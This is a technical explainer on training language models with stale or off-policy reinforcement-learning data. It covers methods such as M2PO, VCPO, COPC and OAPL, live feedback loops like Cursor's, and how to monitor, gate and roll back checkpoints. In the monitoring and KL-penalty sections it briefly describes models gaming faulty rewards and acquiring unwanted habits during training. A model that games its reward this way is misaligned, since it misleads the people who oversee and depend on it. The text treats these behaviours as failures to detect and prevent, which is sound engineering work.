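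Suppose 1,000 tokens have positive advantages, and 990 of them have a ratio of 1.1 while the other ten have a ratio of 10. M₂ is then about 0.062. PPO's clipping would remove all ten extreme tokens, but M2PO masks only five, which brings M₂ down to 0.036. The other five keep their weight of 10. M2PO therefore keeps more of the data than PPO, but individual tokens can add more noise.

Like PPO, M2PO limits only tokens that have already moved in the direction of the update, so it does not limit a token with a ratio of 3 and a negative advantage. It also lets old data reinforce a token well past the point where PPO would stop, which may weaken the protection against overshoot.

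The team trained six models on maths problems. The table gives the average score on eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, stale data | M2PO, stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

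M2PO on stale data matched or beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models, and came within half a point for the sixth. Results were similar on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming contests.

These results show that a model can learn well from very old data, but not that the age of the data makes no difference. The comparison has no M2PO runs on fresh data, so M2PO may simply be a better method that would have done even better with fresh data. The reported scores also come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks. This choice inflates the scores somewhat and would hide a decline late in training.

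*BAPO* (Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping) addresses an imbalance between rewarded and penalised tokens. Penalised tokens usually outnumber rewarded ones, partly because the model fails often early in training and writes longer responses to hard problems. Clipping adds to the imbalance because unlikely tokens tend to have the most extreme ratios, so a fixed upper limit blocks many of those that led to success. Training then reinforces what the model already does most often, and its responses become less varied.

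BAPO starts each update with a narrow clipping range, then raises the upper and lower limits in small steps until rewarded tokens make up a chosen share of the update. Raising the upper limit admits more rewarded tokens, while raising the lower limit excludes more penalised tokens that have already become less likely. In preliminary runs with fixed ranges, a higher upper limit improved performance and kept responses more varied, while a looser lower limit worsened performance and made them less varied.

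In training on a set of reasoning problems, the method did better than fixed clipping at every data age tested. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 87.1 on AIME 2024 and 80.0 on AIME 2025, two sets of competition maths problems. The method introduces bias, because the balance of the update depends partly on a target an engineer chose. The higher upper limit also allows old data to keep reinforcing a behaviour for longer as it becomes more common.

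### Smaller steps when the weights are uneven

Limits on ratios still leave some batches much noisier than others. Huang and colleagues therefore reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, in a method called Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO). The rule is

learning rate = normal rate × √(current share / on-policy share)

Each share is the effective sample size divided by the batch size. The learning rate scales with the square root of the share, so it halves if the share falls from 100% to 25%. Engineers use the same rule with Adam when they change the real batch size.

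VCPO measures the on-policy share in an initial on-policy step, and numerical mismatch can put it below 100%. If it were 50%, a later fall to 20% would multiply the learning rate by √(0.20/0.50), or about 0.6. VCPO caps the ratios in the update at 8 but calculates the effective sample size from the uncapped ratios, so the cap cannot inflate it.

The method's other part is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

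b = Σ w²g²R / Σ w²g²

Here w is a rollout's importance ratio, g is the length of its gradient ∇ log π, and R is its reward. Suppose a batch has two rollouts with equally long gradients. One failed and has a weight of 2, while the other succeeded and has a weight of 0.5. The plain average reward, 0.5, would give them weighted advantages of −1 and +0.25. The new baseline is about 0.06, which changes these to −0.12 and +0.47, so the rollout with the larger weight no longer dominates the update.

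Calculating the baseline requires the length of every rollout's gradient. A naive implementation would double the computing time for the update. Huang and colleagues instead keep two running sums of the gradients, one weighted by reward and one without that weighting, and combine them once they know the baseline. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this made each training step 19% slower and used 14% more memory.

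The table compares VCPO with fully synchronous training. The AIME task allowed the model to use tools over several turns.

| Test | Maximum lag with VCPO | Synchronous score | VCPO score | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

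The team's headline speed-up of 2.5 times comes from the AIME task, with a lag of only two updates. Faster updates account for a factor of about 1.8. The rest comes from needing 220 updates instead of 300, which is less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two scores is about a third of a problem.

In a separate test with much older data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably with a lag of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. This does not imply a further speed-up, because the hardware was already fully busy at a lag of ten updates.

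VCPO may be less helpful against noisy rewards. Effective sample size depends only on the importance ratios, so it would be 100% for a fresh batch even if the rewards were completely random, and VCPO's rule would not reduce the learning rate. The baseline can reduce noise in such a batch but cannot restore information that the rewards lack.

### Correcting old advantages

Hu and colleagues' method, COPC, corrects stale advantages as well as importance ratios. It uses a critic to break each advantage into parts. The critic predicts the final reward before and after each token, and the change in its prediction measures how much that token helped or hurt. In the settings the team used, a token's advantage is the sum of the changes for that token and all later ones.

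COPC multiplies each later change by that token's importance ratio, clipped to a range around 1, so continuations that the current model is more likely to write count for more. A separate rule masks tokens whose own ratios are too extreme.

In the earlier example of a coding agent's rewrites, exact ratios raised the estimated success rate from 30% to 70%. Suppose a single later choice accounts for this difference. If the ratios are limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, successes have a total weight of 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 and failures 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the corrected estimate is only 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.56), or about 39%. A wider range would remove more of the bias but allow more noise.

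The best range for advantages depends on how strict the masking is. In runs with data that was 8, 12 or 16 updates old, widening the range improved accuracy with strict masking but reduced it with lenient masking. Tuning the settings one at a time could therefore miss the best combination, although many combinations worked well.

On maths problems with a code tool, COPC scored 50.3 on average, compared with 48.3 for AReaL's method and 43.6 for asynchronous PPO. On questions that required a search tool, it scored 44.6, compared with 41.8 for AReaL's method, and most of the other methods collapsed late in training. The maths results stayed similar as staleness rose from 8 to 64 updates. The tests were reasonably demanding because the model had to use tools, but the answers were easy to check.

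The correction adds about 1% to the step time of asynchronous PPO, which is 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. But it needs a critic, which GRPO doesn't use.

### An objective with a stopping point

OAPL, which Ritter and colleagues developed, replaces the policy gradient with an objective designed for old data. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the version that generated the rollouts:

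average reward − β × KL divergence from that version

The best policy for this goal has a simple formula. Each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the reward, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A response's log-ratio should therefore satisfy

β × log-ratio = R − V, where V = β × log(average of e^(R/β))

The average in V is over a group of responses to the same prompt. OAPL minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation, without importance weights or clipping.

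Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the others fail. With β = 1, V is about 0.36. The successful response should become 1.9 times as likely, and each failed one 0.7 times as likely. This raises the success rate from 25% to about 48%. Further OAPL updates on the same data would then leave the rate there, whereas an unclipped policy gradient computed from old data would keep raising it.

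This should limit overshoot, but Ritter and colleagues do not test for it. The target is only as reliable as the evidence in the old rollouts. It also moves each time the generating model is updated, so with the same β, the success rate would rise to about 71% after the second round and 87% after the third. A faulty reward could still push the model further with each round. The team uses two different values of β, one in V and one in the squared difference, so the stopping point doesn't exactly match the theory.

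In the maths tests, OAPL sent new weights to the generating machines every 50 updates, while GRPO used data at most one update old. Both methods started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. OAPL was more accurate on all three competition benchmarks, based on the average of the best scores from three runs. Its responses also stayed more varied, and training remained stable with an interval of 100 updates.

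The coding test used data up to about 400 updates old. The team generated eight responses to each problem, dropped the problems the model never solved, and trained on the rest for one pass. They then generated a second set of responses for 4,000 problems and trained on it for four passes. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. Training it took about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

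The comparison has some weaknesses. The team could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also reported whichever of OAPL's four checkpoints scored best on the test benchmark. Some of DeepCoder's responses came from an early stage with a lower length limit, but counting each of those as half a response still gives a total of about 580,000. Even if these details favour OAPL somewhat, it used far fewer responses than DeepCoder.

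OAPL cannot be used directly with one response per prompt. If a group has only one response, V equals that response's reward, so R − V is always zero and the model learns only not to change. A live product would need another way to estimate V.

### Keeping the data from getting old

Training systems can also limit staleness before any correction is needed. AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training and uses the oldest waiting rollouts first. Li and colleagues describe another system, DORA, which allows only a limited range of model versions at once. It moves the range forward only after collecting every rollout from the oldest version. With either approach, a tight limit leaves some machines waiting.

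Periodic asynchrony overlaps generation and training without creating staleness. The generating machines use the same weights for the whole batch. The trainer calculates gradients as each group of rollouts arrives, but updates the weights only after the last group. This is mathematically the same as ordinary on-policy training. However, the slowest rollout still delays the update, so periodic asynchrony saves less time than full asynchrony when a few rollouts take much longer than the rest.

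Li and colleagues' method, Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness (PACE), discards finished rollouts when too many are waiting. If 4,000 rollouts are waiting and each update uses 500, a new arrival will wait about eight updates. With a pool of 1,000, it will wait about two. If the target is 1,000 and the pool holds 4,000, PACE aims to reject 75% of the rollouts. It smooths this rate over time so that a brief surplus does not cause a sudden change.

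Rejecting the oldest rollouts could remove too many hard problems, because these tend to need long rollouts, which take more updates to finish. PACE therefore measures how much the probabilities of the generated text have changed since it was written. If they have hardly changed, the updates made during generation have little effect on the ranking. Time spent waiting after completion always counts in full.

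On maths problems, PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. In the same amount of time, its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of asynchronous training without rejection. The method wastes the compute spent on discarded rollouts, and it would be less suitable for live feedback, where discarding a rollout also discards a user's reaction.

### What stable maths training can and cannot show

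These experiments took their rewards mostly from automatic checks of maths answers, with some tests on code, puzzles and search questions, and none trained a model on human feedback. Their rewards can contain errors, but they are much less noisy than the reactions of software developers.

The teams tested their models on problems outside the training set, which can reveal a collapse or simple memorisation. But the tests measured much the same thing as the training reward, namely whether the answer was correct. They included no separate measure of quality that could fall while the reward kept rising, so they could not detect most forms of reward hacking.

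An overshoot would also be hard to see in these results, because the maths scores do not show how often a model used a particular habit, and the M2PO and OAPL results come from the best checkpoints. The methods may also affect overshoot differently, since OAPL stops at a target for each round of data, while M2PO and BAPO let old data reinforce some tokens for longer than PPO would. All three improved maths scores compared with ordinary GRPO or fixed clipping.

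A better test would be to train with each method on both fresh and old data, then use a gold model to compare true quality at equal KL divergence. Adding random errors to the reward would show whether the methods still work when feedback is as noisy as in a live product.

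## Setting batch size, data age and the stopping point in a live system

A live product receives a limited number of reactions an hour, so a larger batch takes longer to collect. The trainer can make up for the wait by using a large batch for several updates, but every update after the first is off-policy.

### Three ways to use five hours of traffic

A hypothetical product collects 100,000 rated interactions an hour and has a gradient noise scale of 500,000. Under the progress rule, an update on B interactions achieves 1/(1 + 500,000/B) of the largest possible gain from one step. One unit of progress in the table equals that largest gain.

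| Schedule | Progress per update | Progress in five hours | Age of the data at the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update on 500,000 interactions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ten updates on 50,000 each, with a deployment after each one | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |
| One batch of 500,000 split into ten updates, with one deployment at the end | 0.09 | 0.91, if old data are as good as fresh | 9 updates |

Ten deployments would give nearly twice the progress of one large update, with entirely fresh data, but the team would have to test and release a new version every half hour. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests completions as a developer types, comes fairly close to that pace. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle,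 and users can accept a suggestion with one keypress. Composer has longer tasks and a longer cycle.

Splitting the batch without redeploying nominally gives the same 0.91. The first of the ten updates uses fresh data, so the schedule still matches the single large update if the other nine keep half their value on average. Splitting may well be worthwhile if speed is the only criterion.

The danger is that training can overshoot a behaviour's best level. In the frozen-gradient model, a step size tuned for 50,000 interactions closes one eleventh of the gap to that level, so ten steps close ten elevenths. But some behaviours respond to training more strongly than others, and this schedule would overshoot for any that responds more than 1.1 times as strongly as the one modelled. The threshold is twice as strongly for the single large update and 11 times for the ten deployments. If the team also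 forgot to reduce the step size when it split the batch, the model would end up past the best level and four times as far from it as it started.

The team gains more by splitting when the noise scale is smaller. If the noise scale were 5 million instead of 500,000, ten small updates would make only 9% more progress than one large one. If it were 50,000, they would make five and a half times as much progress as the large one.

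A single update on a large batch is therefore the right choice when deployment is slow and the noise scale is well above the number of interactions collected between deployments. It sacrifices little progress and keeps the data fresh. Jackson and colleagues' remark that progress is visible only with large batches suggests that Composer meets these conditions.

When the noise scale is lower, a few updates per batch are a reasonable compromise. In the example, two updates would make 0.67 units of progress and four would make 0.80, so most of the benefit comes from the first few splits. Thinking Machines recommends one update per batch by default and two to four for teams that want to experiment. For asynchronous training, it suggests starting with a maximum data age below five steps.

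Testing and release also take time. If they took two of the five hours, users would spend those two hours generating data with a version that the trainer was about to replace. The team could discard these interactions and train on the other 300,000, which lowers progress from 0.50 to 0.38, or keep them, which leaves 40% of each batch one update old. Data one update old did little harm in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, so keeping the interactions is probably better.

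### Feedback that arrives late

Waiting for user feedback can make the data old before training on them begins. If feedback takes D hours and the trainer makes one update every C hours, the data are on average D/C updates old when the trainer first uses them.

Composer gets its feedback within an hour. With one update every five hours, at least 80% of the interactions in each batch would come from the current version and the rest from the previous one. If users took 12 hours to respond, about 60% would come from two versions earlier and 40% from three versions earlier.

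The trainer could instead pause until all the reactions to the current version had arrived. The data would then be fresh, but each update would take 17 hours instead of five, and the model would improve less than a third as fast.

Agents' tasks are becoming much longer. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*, a French news report from 2026, describes a Cursor workspace that keeps its context over months of work and delegates tasks to thousands of sub-agents. If a user judged such a project only after 30 days, a trainer that updated every five hours would have made 144 updates by then. Live training on such projects would need an earlier signal, such as the user's reaction to each finished part.

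Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting the loop to feedback that is rarer but clearer. Less feedback can be enough, but only if it is much clearer. Suppose one verdict on a whole task replaces ten reactions to single edits. Five hours of traffic then produces 50,000 verdicts instead of 500,000 reactions, so the noise scale must fall to a tenth for each update to achieve as much as before.

Random reward errors multiply the noise scale by 1/J², where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. To cut the noise scale tenfold, J would therefore have to rise by a factor of √10, for example from 0.3 to 0.95. Even that might not be enough, because each verdict covers many more decisions, which makes it harder to tell which ones were good.

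Late feedback can also skew the batch toward short tasks, because users react to those first, just as short rollouts finish first in asynchronous training. Grouping interactions by when the task began avoids this, but the trainer then has to wait for the slowest users or set a deadline that excludes them.

### Which old policy limits the step

Some stale data is unavoidable when feedback is slow. PPO can make better use of it if the trainer separates two policies that the original method treats as one. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that PPO uses its "old" policy for two purposes. One is to calculate the importance ratio, which requires the behaviour policy that generated the data. The other is to limit how fast the model changes, using any recent version of the model as the reference, which they call the proximal policy.

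With separate policies, the objective for each token becomes

(π_prox / π_behav) × min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where r = π / π_prox

Here π is the current policy's probability for the token, π_behav is the behaviour policy's, π_prox is the proximal policy's, and A is the advantage. AReaL splits the ratio into two factors in the same way.

Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by storing data for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. Each iteration collected 65,536 game steps and, with their settings, made 24 updates. When they used a recent policy for both the importance ratios and clipping, the ratios were wrong, and even slightly old data made training highly unstable. Pan found the same mistake in his PPO runs. When they used the behaviour policy for both, training on slightly old data was stable but unnecessarily slow, because clipping kept the model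 close to an outdated version. With separate policies, performance hardly fell until the data were about eight iterations old, or roughly 190 updates. For very old data, the extra restraint from using the behaviour policy for both became helpful again.

The choice of reference also matters when a team changes its schedule. With one update per batch and the latest version as the reference, PPO's clipping does nothing, so only the learning rate limits the step. If the team split the batch into ten and made an update on each part, clipping would provide some protection.

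Hilton and colleagues make the limit independent of the schedule by using a moving average of the model's recent weights as the proximal policy. When they made the batch smaller by a factor of c, they divided Adam's step size by √c and made the average reach back c times as many updates. Going from 256 parallel games to one then changed the final score by only 0.052 on a normalised scale. These rules work only for batches well below the noise scale, and the average adds about 30% to PPO's computation. None of the experiments used a language model.

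They also suggest watching the share of ratios that clipping affects. If it is far below 1%, the limit is probably too loose to matter. If it is far above 10% with one pass through the data, the learning rate is often too high.

### What OpenAI Five showed about old and reused data

OpenAI encountered the problem of long tasks in 2018, when it trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. Games lasted up to two hours, and at first each machine played a whole game before sending its data to the trainer. By then the data could be thousands of updates old. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting gradients as "often useless or destructive".

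OpenAI solved this by sending about 30 seconds of play at a time and loading new weights about once a minute, even in the middle of a game. It published a new version of the model every 32 updates and kept staleness between zero and one version.

The team then tested staleness on smaller runs, which covered about the first week of training. A delay of about eight versions, which is only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Learning also took about twice as long when the trainer used each sample two or three times on average, and at about six times the model seemed to stop improving at a low level of skill. The effect of reuse is harder to isolate than the effect of staleness, because the team increased reuse by running fewer games, which also made the data less varied.

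Larger batches helped, but with diminishing returns. With a batch eight times as large, training reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast early on. The team did not retune the learning rate for each batch size, which may have reduced the benefit of the larger batches.

These results support Cursor's view that off-policy training is harder, but they cover only learning speed, not over-optimisation. Hilton and colleagues' later work suggests that using separate behaviour and proximal policies might have reduced the slowdown.

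OpenAI also found that a synchronous run on perfectly fresh data (a staleness of zero) learned about as much per iteration as the normal asynchronous run, but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill. For a live team, too, a small delay can be worth accepting if it allows many more updates, but a delay of hundreds of updates probably isn't.

### Reading the curves together

After every update, a team running a live loop has to decide whether to release the new version, keep training or go back to an earlier one. The team needs more than one curve to decide, because the three main failures look alike on some measures and different on others.

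| Measure | Overshoot of a sound objective | Optimisation of a faulty proxy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on fresh responses | Levels off or dips slightly | Keeps rising | Falls suddenly |
| Independent measure of quality | Levels off or dips slightly | Peaks, then falls | Falls suddenly |
| Rate of the affected behaviour | Passes its best level, then turns back when fresh data arrive | Keeps moving in one direction | Many rates may change at once |
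| KL divergence from the starting model | May look normal | Usually keeps rising | May jump |
| KL divergence between the generating and learning versions | Often high before fresh data arrive | Can stay low | May spike |
| Effective sample size | May be low while the data are old | Can stay close to the full batch | May fall first |

These patterns are typical, but they aren't firm rules. Thinking Machines has found that training is stable when the divergence between the generating and learning versions of the model is below 0.01, and treats a higher value as a sign of a numerical or other problem.

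Training reward alone cannot show when further training stops helping. If the reward is a faulty proxy, it keeps rising after actual performance starts to fall. When feedback arrives late, the reward measures a version of the model that the trainer has already replaced. Training reward can also look healthy before a collapse, as it did in several of the unstable runs by Song and colleagues.

Even when the reward is sound, its average changes little near the peak, so noise can hide the start of a decline. In the example of clarifying questions, the best attainable policy asked on 78% of ambiguous prompts and 7% of clear ones. If training pushes these rates to 93% and 20%, the average reward falls by about 0.012. With 10,000 interactions before and after, and a standard deviation of 0.5 per reward, that drop is only 1.7 times its standard error. But the share of sessions in which the policy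 asks a question rises from 21% to 35%, which is about 21 times its standard error.

The rate of a behaviour is therefore a much more sensitive warning than the reward. But it does not show which level is best, so the team still needs a measure of quality to tell whether more questions are an improvement.

Some rates can be interpreted only together. Jain reports that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is relative, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, and the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions. If the acceptance rate started at 30%, for example, rejections would fall by about 30%. On its own, a rising acceptance rate could also mean that the model had stopped making useful suggestions whenever it was unsure.

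Tab's reward limits how cautious the model should become. In the simplified version that Jain describes, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if users are more than 25% likely to accept it, and withholding suggestions above that threshold lowers the expected reward.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes some habits that the Cursor team caught by monitoring the model's behaviour in simulated training. The model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal tool. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. It also has separate tests for ambiguous requests, unwanted edits, code quality, following instructions and handling interruptions.

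Average performance and the best result from several attempts at the same task are also useful to track together. If the average rises while the best result stops improving, the model may be repeating a few reliable solutions and losing variety. Both measures rose in Composer 2's simulated training.

### The best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

Suppose a team saves ten equally good checkpoints, and users keep 70% of the edits from each. The team measures each checkpoint on 10,000 interactions, so the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 70.7%, although it is no better than the others. With 100 checkpoints, the winner would score about 71.2%.

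If the checkpoints really differ, choosing the one with the best measured score does help, but the true gain is smaller than the measured gain. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the chosen checkpoint would on average measure 0.84 points better than the average checkpoint but be only 0.25 points better. The same effect occurs when a noisy reward is used to select one response from many.

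The team can remove the bias by testing the winner again on new interactions and using only the new result to estimate its quality. Combining the two results would keep part of the bias. The second test should also include the version already in production, since the team is deciding whether to replace it.

The same bias can create a false turning point. If eleven checkpoints are equally good, the last has a 91% chance of scoring below the best of the first ten. A team that stopped at the first apparent decline would nearly always stop when quality had not declined.

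Waiting for three lower results in a row hardly helps, because three more equally good checkpoints would all score below the earlier best 77% of the time. It is better to compare the latest checkpoint with the earlier best on fresh interactions, and to stop only if the latest scores lower by more than noise can easily explain.

### Tests before and after release

A regression gate is a test that a new version must pass before release, as Composer must pass CursorBench. Gates are good at catching sudden damage, such as broken output after a collapse, but they can miss small losses in one version after another.

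Suppose the difference between two versions' benchmark scores has a standard error of one point, and the gate blocks any version that scores more than two points below the previous one. A version that is truly 0.2 points worse will pass about 96% of the time. Twenty such versions in a row would make the model four points worse. Comparing the newest version with the one from twenty releases earlier, using the same two-point threshold, would detect that loss about 98% of the time, so a gate should compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

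Cursor averages CursorBench results over several passes to reduce noise from random variation in the model's answers, but this doesn't make the tasks more representative of what users ask. A team that uses the same tasks to approve hundreds of checkpoints will also gradually select models that happen to suit those tasks. Cursor regularly updates the benchmark to match how developers use the product, which should reduce this problem, but the team then has to rerun older model versions to keep the comparison fair.

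Some important qualities are hard to benchmark. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor says that existing benchmarks are not very good at measuring communication style or the model's judgement of how much effort a task needs. A/B tests can measure some of these qualities because real users judge the model. RLinf's open version of Cursor's loop ends with an A/B test, and the team releases a new model only if users accept more of its suggestions.

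An A/B test lasting a few hours cannot detect a harm that takes weeks to appear. It can also repeat the reward's errors, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did. A slow harm is hard to trace in a loop this fast. If a bug takes two weeks to appear, Cursor could have released 67 more checkpoints by then.

A team can measure slow harms by keeping a small group of users on a frozen older version. In the illustrative product, 1% of users would produce about 336,000 interactions in two weeks. If about 70% of edits normally persist, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.2 percentage points, or somewhat larger because reactions from the same user are not independent. The team should assign versions by user instead of by request, so that each person's later experience reflects one version. It should also look at outcomes that the reward doesn't use, such as how much of the agent's code developers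 have to repair later.

This comparison shows the combined effect of all the updates since the freeze, so it cannot identify which update caused a problem. Users in the frozen group also miss any real improvements while the comparison runs.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint limits further damage from a bad release, but it doesn't repair code that users have already accepted. It can also take time, as it did with GPT-4o.

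Any further steps depend on the type of failure. A slight overshoot may not need a rollback, because the next fresh batch should push the behaviour back towards its best level. After a collapse, the team should restore the earlier weights and the optimiser's running averages, then reduce the learning rate or the age of the data. If the reward is faulty, restoring the weights helps only temporarily, because the model will learn the same habit again.

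After a rollback, interactions from the withdrawn version are off-policy for the restored one, so the trainer should discard them or weight them by their importance ratios. This requires a record of which version generated each response. In its simulated training, Cursor already stores completed groups of rollouts with such a label, so that the trainer can decide after a restart whether to use them. Even if the trainer no longer learns from the withdrawn version's interactions, they are still useful as evidence of what went wrong.

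### Limits on how far the model can move

A team can also restrict training in advance with a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model runs extra tests in 1% of sessions, and doing so raises the reward by 0.2. With a penalty strength of β, the best policy multiplies the odds of running them by e^(0.2/β). The share of sessions with extra tests would rise to about 7% with β = 0.1, 36% with β = 0.05 and over 99% with β = 0.02.

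A reward hack that also started at 1% and raised the reward by 0.2 would grow by the same amount. The penalty limits both equally because it depends only on probability and reward. A strong penalty therefore protects users from unknown flaws in the reward but also holds back real improvements, while a weak one lets both hacks and improvements grow more.

In a loop that runs for months, the choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty. A penalty measured from the original model will eventually prevent almost all further learning, including about new tools and new kinds of request. A penalty measured from the last release limits each step but not the total change. For small changes in a constant direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a hundred releases that each move the model by 0.0001 nats can take it about 1 nat from where it started.

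Using both references is a reasonable compromise. A limit on drift from the last release guards against a single bad update. A much looser limit on drift from an older, well-tested version can trigger a careful review instead of an automatic stop. If the review finds that the changes are real improvements, the team can make the reviewed version the new reference.

Early stopping is simpler, but it halts changes to every behaviour at once. The model may be asking too many questions while still learning to write better tests, and stopping would prevent both further harm and further improvement. If monitoring shows which behaviour has gone too far, it is usually better to correct that behaviour's reward and continue with fresh data. Stopping makes more sense when independently measured quality is falling and the team cannot find the cause.
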